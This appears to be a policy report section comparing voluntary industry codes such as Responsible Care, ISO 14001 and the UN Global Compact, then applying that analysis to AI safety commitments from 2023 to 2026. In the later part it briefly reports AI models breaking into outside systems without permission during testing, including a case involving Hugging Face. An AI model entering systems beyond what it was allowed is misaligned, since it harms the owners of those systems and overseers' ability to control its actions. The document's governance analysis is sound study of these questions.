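When NGOs complained that the UN Global Compact was weakly enforced, it pointed to more than 2,000 enterprises it had excluded (Common Dreams 2011). This did not satisfy a team of inspectors, who faulted its entry criteria and monitoring. According to Berliner and Prakash, the Compact expelled members only for failing to file reports, so a company with a very poor record could stay as long as it kept filing them.

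### Checking matters more than the zone

| Scheme | Who controls it | Who checks members | Members compared with non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990s | Firms | Members themselves | No faster improvement |
| Responsible Care, after 2005 | Firms | Outside monitors | Less pollution |
| ISO 14001 | Standards bodies, with heavy input from multinationals | Usually outside auditors | Fewer breaches of air rules in the US; mixed results elsewhere |
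| Global Compact | UN and firms | Nobody | More policies, no fall in serious problems |

The pattern fits the prediction about monitoring but gives less support to the triangle itself. Responsible Care produced different results at almost the same position on the triangle, and the UN's share of control over the Compact did not make up for the lack of monitoring. For judging whether a scheme works, it is therefore more useful to look first at who inspects its members, and then at who sits on its board.

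This comparison still covers only three schemes and uses a different measure of success for each. ISO 14001 might do better than the Compact because certification is expensive, which deters companies that don't intend to act. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King adds that effective schemes back up monitoring with pressure from NGOs or the threat of regulation to discipline their members.

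### Do pledges displace the law?

A scheme can improve its members' conduct and still do harm if it prevents a law that would have improved everyone's. The firm in the earlier example, for which the threat of a law had an expected cost of 4, would be tempted to support such a scheme. If a pledge that costs 1 halves the chance of the law, the firm's total expected cost falls from 4 to 3, even if the pledge does nothing for the environment.

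Researchers can test whether pledges have this effect on political opinion by running experiments, which avoid self-selection because the researchers decide who hears about a pledge. In the experiments mentioned earlier, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, 2018) found that even modest voluntary programmes had this effect on voters, activists and government officials. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

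That last finding limits the strategy, because a single firm cannot head off a law alone, and each firm would prefer its competitors to pay for the pledge, as in the waste-water problem. The finding also gives trade associations a reason to enrol their whole industry, as Responsible Care did with its association's members. The experiments' main weakness is that they measured what people said they wanted. Legislators also respond to lobbying, elections and disasters, and no experiment of this kind can show that a particular law failed because of a pledge.

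Displacing a law need not be bad. Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* models how regulators, companies and activists who organise boycotts interact. In the model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* adds that the benefits of self-regulation may be smaller than those of a law and depend on companies keeping their promises.

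In *Regulation and Economic Globalization*, Mayer and Gereffi hypothesize that the limits of private schemes will instead revive interest in public regulation, because so much production remains outside the schemes and companies often ignore the codes they adopt. A pledge could first weaken demand for a law, then revive that demand if a scandal shows that companies did not keep the pledge.

Abbott and Snidal argue that private standards work well when states and intergovernmental organisations orchestrate them, and they could reply that a competent orchestrator would maintain the threat of law. That reply is fair, but it relies on the judgement of public officials, and modest pledges made officials, among others, less keen on strict regulation.

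### Does state backing help?

If voluntary schemes fall short because they lack orchestration, those with government support should do better than those without it. The record of voluntary programmes run by governments is mixed. Members of 33/50, an American programme on toxic chemicals, cut their releases significantly, according to work by Khanna and Damon (1999) cited by Potoski and Prakash. Electric utilities that promised the federal government they would reduce their carbon dioxide emissions did no better than utilities that made no promise. Berliner and Prakash think the UN's backing made membership of the Global Compact more attractive to firms that wanted goodwill without the effort.

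Potoski and Prakash also looked at which public policies led facilities to adopt ISO 14001. Facilities that were inspected often had a 2.6 per cent predicted chance of adopting it, compared with 1.9 per cent for those inspected rarely. Strict state rules on hazardous air pollutants also made adoption more likely. Gentler encouragement had no detectable effect. For example, about 25 states offered legal protection to companies that found and disclosed their own violations, but facilities in those states were no more likely to adopt the standard. Those facilities also spent about 6 percentage points more of their time in breach of the rules, though this may be because states with poor compliance were more likely to pass such laws.

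The nuclear industry offers a stronger case for combining private rules with government enforcement. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees's judgement that the institute greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. But the industry had few companies and little competition, so its members had less incentive to cheat than chemical companies did.

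Locke (2013) studied global supply chains using internal audits, 700 interviews and visits to more than 120 factories in 14 countries, including suppliers to Nike and HP. He concluded that improving working conditions takes both private and public regulation. He had exceptional access, but it came through large brands, and conditions may be worse in factories that supply lesser-known buyers.

*Certifying China* (Sun 2022) examines environmental labels for seafood, palm oil and tea in China, which allows a comparison between industries under one government. A national industry association led the adoption of seafood certification, while the main palm oil scheme entered the country with what Sun calls "lukewarm state support". Sun describes the tea industry as having good conditions for transnational certification but nothing to get it started.

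The state's part in certification can be modest. In the 1990s, the manager of a state-owned tea company in Jiangxi province could not find enough customers. A centre affiliated with the agriculture ministry helped him attend an international trade fair, where German merchants told him they would be interested if his tea had organic certification. They first ordered 200 kilograms. By 2017, his company was exporting more than 1,000 tonnes of certified tea a year. This resembles facilitative orchestration, since a public body made the introduction, while private buyers asked for certification and private auditors assessed the farms. But Sun asks why companies adopt certification, and a company that adopts a label may already have farmed in the required way. The auditors who visited in 1997 judged that the farms already met the standard.

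### Bartley's objection: the state is already there

In *Rules without Rights*, Bartley argues that transnational standards often fail because their backers try to go around the local state. He calls this the "hope of transcendence", the belief that a factory or forest anywhere can reach the best global practice if its buyers insist. He names Abbott and Snidal among the scholars who treat poorer countries as "empty spaces" for global rules to fill. In his view, these countries already have governments, land claims, police and unions, which determine what a rule can achieve.

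Bartley compares forestry and labour standards in Indonesia and China, mainly through interviews and documents. In 1990, the Rainforest Alliance, an American NGO, certified the teak plantations of Java's state forestry company as well managed. By 2001, violent clashes between the company's armed guards and villagers had become impossible to ignore, and the NGO suspended the certificates. Auditors who could assess how the company grew trees could not settle who had a right to the forest. The company later disarmed its guards and regained some of the certificates, but villagers still had little control over the land.

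In south China, the shoe manufacturer Yue Yuen at first falsified records for the brands' auditors. Under continued scrutiny, it replaced toxic glues and set up counselling rooms. The company had won praise for doing more than the law required, but in 2014 more than 40,000 of its workers went on strike for ten days after discovering that it had not paid legally required social insurance contributions. Some also demanded their own representatives, and the police detained activists.

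Bartley also found that Forest Stewardship Council certification grew quickly in authoritarian China, though on a weak basis, while few forests in democratic Indonesia were certified. High standards may be easier to implement where people cannot contest them. His cases explain well how schemes go wrong, but they cannot show how much worse conditions would have been without them.

Abbott and Snidal have a partial answer, which is that states should steer private standards. On this view, the Yue Yuen case could count as a failure to orchestrate, since the missing contributions might have come to light sooner if someone had connected the brands' auditors with the local authorities. The answer works less well for the workers who wanted their own union, because the Chinese state controlled the official one and no orchestrator in Geneva or Washington could make it accept a rival. Orchestration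 helps only if the state that has authority over the workplace shares the standard's aim, or if someone else has enough leverage to change its policy.

### Could any evidence count against the theory?

Abbott and Snidal's condition that private schemes need proper orchestration makes their theory nearly impossible to refute if it is used to explain every failure. When a private scheme fails, they can say that nobody orchestrated it properly. They also hold that states and IGOs orchestrate far too little, so they can say this about most failures. If a scheme fails despite public support, as the Global Compact seems to have done in the United States, they can say that it was the wrong kind of support.

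The condition is still reasonable, but Abbott and Snidal would need to say in advance what counts as adequate orchestration. Otherwise, any failure could be blamed on inadequate orchestration. They might specify that a public body must require independent audits and withdraw a valuable benefit from companies that fail them. Researchers could then compare members' conduct before and after the public body stepped in, using similar schemes without such support as the comparison group. If conduct did not improve, that would count against the theory.

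That test needs a measure of orchestration that does not depend on whether the scheme succeeded. Köhne Godoy and Westerwinter (2022), in *Orchestrating Transnational Governance?*, took a step towards one with a dataset on cooperation between 55 IGOs and 55 public-private initiatives from 2009 to 2020. They use it to explain why the organisations work together, so the test would still need data on what the companies did.

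The 2005 change to Responsible Care is the nearest thing to such a before-and-after test, and it supports the claim about monitoring better than the claim about orchestration. The industry's own scheme brought in the outside monitors. King, citing a federal government report, says his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the scheme. If published criticism can prompt an industry to repair its own code, some private schemes may improve without a state or an IGO steering them.

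## What does the triangle show about AI principles and voluntary commitments?

Technology companies signed voluntary codes long before they signed any about AI. In a 2019 article, Gorwa placed 13 sets of rules for online content in Europe on the triangle. His map is a useful precedent because Google, Microsoft and Facebook (now Meta) appear in it repeatedly and have since made commitments on AI.

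### Gorwa's map of online content rules

| Who controls | Rules on Gorwa's map |
|---|---|
| States | Germany's 2017 law on social networks; the EU's audiovisual media directive |
| Firms | Twitter's Trust and Safety Council; the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism; Facebook's Oversight Body |
| NGOs | Manila Principles on legal liability; Santa Clara Principles on content moderation |
| States and firms | Safer Social Networking Principles; EU codes on hate speech and on disinformation; Christchurch Call on terrorist content |
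| Firms and NGOs | Global Network Initiative |
| All three | Dynamic Coalition on Platform Responsibility |

The two state entries are binding laws, which Abbott and Snidal's definition of voluntary standards would exclude. Gorwa includes them because voluntary schemes build on these laws or are meant to replace them.

The largest group of voluntary schemes belongs to states and firms. NGOs drove many of the codes in manufacturing, but Gorwa finds that governments, especially the European Commission and security officials, had a larger part in those for online content and left civil society out of most of the talks. The clearest case is the hate speech code, which the companies agreed to after almost two years of meetings with EU governments. Such a code can change what millions of people may post, although few of them know that anyone negotiated it.

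The Global Network Initiative has the most developed system of checks. Yahoo, Google and Microsoft founded it in 2008 with human rights groups, investors and academics, while Congress was considering a bill to restrict how American internet firms dealt with foreign censorship. The participants agreed early on to exclude governments, since government demands for user data and takedowns were the problem they wanted to solve. Members report on themselves and submit to independent audits, and the board can put a company that falls short under a 120-day review. But participants sign non-disclosure agreements, and the public sees only the most general audit results. Gorwa credits the initiative with helping to make transparency reports normal. Google began publishing figures on government takedown requests in 2010, and Facebook did so in 2013, after it joined.

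An initiative's membership can be a poor guide to its place in the triangle. Twitter's council had about fifty community groups, NGOs and academics as members, but Gorwa puts it in the firm corner because he found no sign that they had real power over Twitter's policies.

### Where the AI schemes sit

Most of the prominent AI commitments lie on the triangle's edge between states and firms, like the EU's content codes. The placements below are this report's rough readings of who drafted and runs each scheme, not placements made by Abbott and Snidal or by Gorwa.

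| Scheme | Zone | Who drafted it | Who monitors it | Main missing competency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 4 (states and firms) | White House and companies | Nobody | Independence |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 4 | British and South Korean governments and companies | Companies themselves | Independence |
| White House accord, September 2026 | 4, close to the firm corner | White House and companies | Company teams, and auditors the companies hire | Representativeness; independence in part |
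| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | 6 (firms and NGOs), close to 7 | A charity, with companies and others | Nobody | Operational capacity |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also planning a standards body. If they keep control of it, it will belong in zone 2 with the timber industry's own label. It would have plenty of expertise and money, but outsiders would have little reason to regard it as independent.

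The Dumfries House Principles are the hardest to place. King Charles gathered AI leaders at his Scottish estate in September 2026, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private talks, drafted ten principles afterwards. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the foundation worked with people from six companies and from government, universities and charities, and that Britain's AI minister attended the September meeting. Given this broad participation, someone who gives more weight to the minister's presence could place the principles in zone 7.

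The principles ask that AI serve people and the environment, that its benefits be shared fairly, and that humans stay responsible for the most consequential decisions. *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the foundation does not intend them to prescribe a regulatory system. LaCasse, citing the BBC in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the companies signatories, but Faisal reports that the principles have no list of signatories and no enforcement mechanism. Signatures matter because a campaign group can more easily shame a company for breaking a promise it signed.

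The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a diplomatic statement of 10 November 2026 that the Dutch foreign ministry published on Government.nl, sits at the top of the triangle. It states that neither governments nor companies nor international bodies can handle all the risks alone, which is close to Abbott and Snidal's own argument about competencies. Governments that accept this shared responsibility still have to decide who will do which part of the work.

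### Do these commitments fit the theory?

Abbott and Snidal's theory is about rules that each firm would gain by ignoring, and many AI commitments are such rules. Thorough safety testing costs money and can delay a release while competitors go ahead. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A company under less competitive pressure would find it easier to act on such warnings.

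Other AI commitments are partly technical standards. For example, companies gain from using a common method to label AI-generated images, because a label is more useful if everyone's software can read it. Protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it, is a mixed case. A company has commercial reasons to guard them, but it does not bear all the harm if a criminal or a hostile government steals them.

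### What companies did about the 2023 commitments

The 2023 White House commitments are the best-studied of these schemes. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists a May 2023 meeting with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* records that those four companies, along with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, made the first commitments in July. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

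Each company made eight commitments:

- test models for dangerous abilities, using both its own staff and outsiders;
- share information about risks with governments and other companies;
- protect unreleased model weights;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help people to recognise AI-generated content;
- report publicly on what models can and cannot do;
- research risks to society;
- use AI on major social problems.

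The first version of the White House commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. A company that stayed just behind the leaders could therefore release new models that the commitments didn't cover. In September, the White House changed the threshold so that they covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined whether the 16 companies had kept their word. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. One indicator is whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as technical reports, safety policies and blog posts. They used an AI search tool to find more documents,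 but read and scored the evidence themselves. This gave 480 scores, one for each company on each indicator.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest with 13 per cent, or four indicators. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers, all with at least 60 per cent, were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. They may have gained some of their points through membership, since two indicators concern a forum or other mechanism for sharing information.

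Companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. Wang and colleagues used three indicators for each company, so this average means they found adequate evidence in about 8 of 48 cases.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found too little public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. A company that guards its weights well may say little about how, to avoid helping thieves, and so score zero. The researchers also note that the commitment on weight security suits some signatories badly because those companies mostly do not develop models. Since companies have commercial reasons to protect their weights, the 17 per cent probably understates their efforts more than the other scores do. Scores can also be too high, because a company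 could earn a point for a practice that it described well but carried out badly.

The study also cannot show that the commitments changed anything. It has no scores from before 2023 and none for companies that did not sign, so it has the same self-selection problem as research on chemical and environmental codes. OpenAI might have done most of what earned it a score of 83 per cent even without promising the White House anything. Wang and colleagues recognise this and recommend that future signatories report what they did differently because of their commitments.

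The uncertainty results from how the White House designed the scheme. It took part in two of the five stages of regulation, agenda-setting and negotiation, then left implementation to the companies. Nobody had the job of monitoring, so nobody could know when enforcement was due. Wang and colleagues did the monitoring as outsiders, without access to anything the companies kept private. They recommend precise commitments, tailored to each type of company, with a public progress report after, say, six months. The report would take little effort, and it would let researchers distinguish companies that haven't acted from those that have acted without disclosing it.

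### Counting frameworks after Seoul

The commitments that companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 are easier to check. Signatories promised to publish a framework explaining how they would assess severe risks, which risks they would find intolerable, and what they would do if a model came close to posing them. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted published frameworks from 12 of the 20.

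Anyone can count published documents, so companies that missed the February 2025 deadline were easy to identify. But a count does not show whether a framework is strict or whether the company follows it. Each company sets its own thresholds, and a company that sets its thresholds very high can keep its promise without changing its plans. The Global Compact's progress reports had the same weakness.

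California has since turned the Seoul promise into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A voluntary commitment can thus give legislators a model that companies have already accepted, the opposite of the displacement that Malhotra and colleagues found in their experiments.

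### One White House accord under two names

On 29 September 2026, President Trump met the heads of the largest American AI companies and announced a new agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. These are almost certainly two names for one document, since both accounts describe the same meeting, six signatories and four points. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains, and has no technical meaning here.

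The signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed in 2023, are not among them. Each company is to have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
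3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

This is a clear advance on 2023, when the companies promised outside testing of their models but nobody checked the companies themselves. Studies of other industries suggest that outside monitoring matters more than a scheme's position on the triangle, so the third layer is the most promising part of the accord. It is not yet clear how independent the monitoring will be.

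### What the government contributes

The White House supplied the meeting, the publicity and its endorsement, which makes this mostly facilitative orchestration. In December it added deadlines. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the deadlines came out of a meeting between the companies and a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

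| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls and, if possible, convene an independent board committee to review compliance |

A company can meet the December deadline for auditing by signing a contract, and there is no deadline for starting or finishing the audit. The deadline for hiring an auditor is also a month before the deadline for the standards, so the companies will hire people to check controls before deciding what the controls must achieve. Because each company's standards are internal, six auditors could apply six different tests. Environmental auditors under ISO 14001 at least work from the same text at every site.

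The government poses little threat to companies that break the accord. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but Trump opposes new AI legislation and Congress is deadlocked. The accord itself creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Duball notes that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive the public. That power is one of the few ways an American authority could penalise a company for breaking a voluntary promise.

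In Abbott and Snidal's account of bargaining, a company offers less when it thinks a law is unlikely. The accord fits this account because it leaves the standards to the companies, but the account does not explain why they accepted outside auditors. They probably did so partly because of a run of embarrassing incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission during testing, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

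AI companies also face pressure from courts and state legislatures. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over an incident in which its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Anthropic has warned investors about "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A company facing such claims has good reason to want an auditor's report that it can show to a judge. The threat of state action here comes more from California's government and the courts than from the White House.

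### Who chooses the auditors, and what happens to their reports

Each company hires and presumably pays its own auditor, so an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. The audits can still have some value, since ISO 14001 auditors have the same incentive and that scheme seems to have had some success in the United States. But ISO 14001 auditors have a large market, while the few organisations that can evaluate the most advanced AI models have only six possible clients, and losing one would hurt any of them.

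The auditors report to a committee of the company's board, and even independent directors serve the company. If an auditor finds a serious fault and the board does nothing, the accord provides no penalty. The American nuclear industry's inspection institute, by contrast, could turn to a federal regulator. The White House could create something similar without new legislation, for example by buying AI systems only from companies whose auditors publish a summary of their findings. This would be directive orchestration, and the government would have a benefit it could withdraw.

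The accord's largest gap is representativeness. No NGO, union, user group or small AI company signed it. There was an earlier case in August 2026, when leading companies met officials at the White House to discuss the regulation of frontier models, the most advanced ones. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that the government did not publish the resulting rules and that smaller labs were unhappy. A standard written by six large companies could suit them in ways unrelated to safety. An audit that costs OpenAI a trivial share of its revenue might be more than a new competitor could afford, as with the small coffee farmer who needs three labels.

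The signatories disagree about what they have agreed to. Basu reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also called it a start, while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path to self-regulation but finds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks.

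### Too many declarations, or too little private standard-setting?

Floridi (2026) argues that declarations lose force as they multiply. The record since 2023 partly supports this argument. A company can now point to promises made in Washington, Seoul and Dumfries House, and an outsider checking whether it kept them must compare several texts that differ in scope and detail. Each new document also brings good publicity, even if it commits companies to less than an earlier one did. The Dumfries House Principles came two months after the accord and contain nothing comparable to its auditors or board committees.

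Abbott and Snidal would accept part of this, although they also see advantages in variety. Their theory implies that the number of declarations matters less than whether anyone connects them. An orchestrator could, for instance, ask the accord's auditors to check the frameworks that companies published after Seoul. This would add the monitoring that the Seoul commitments lack, without another declaration. On this view, a new document is worth having if it supplies a stage of regulation that the earlier ones left out. The accord does so, at least on paper, but the Dumfries House Principles so far do not.

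Mueller and Yoo (2026) defend private consensus standards, which industry experts agree on among themselves. Abbott and Snidal's theory supports such standards where companies face a coordination problem. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google want a common format for reporting incidents, or a shared way to measure a model's hacking ability, their engineers are better placed to design it than a ministry, and each company will want to use what the others use.

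The theory gives much less support to using consensus to decide when a company must delay or withdraw a model. Each company would gain by ignoring such a rule while its competitors followed it. Consensus also gives every participant something close to a veto, so the rule is likely to be one that the most reluctant company can accept. Private experts could still write the rule, but Abbott and Snidal's argument implies that people from outside the industry should help set the threshold, that someone the companies do not control should check whether they follow it, and that a government should be ready to act if they don't. The planned standards body could be the wrong place to decide how much risk the public should bear, even if it does the technical work well.
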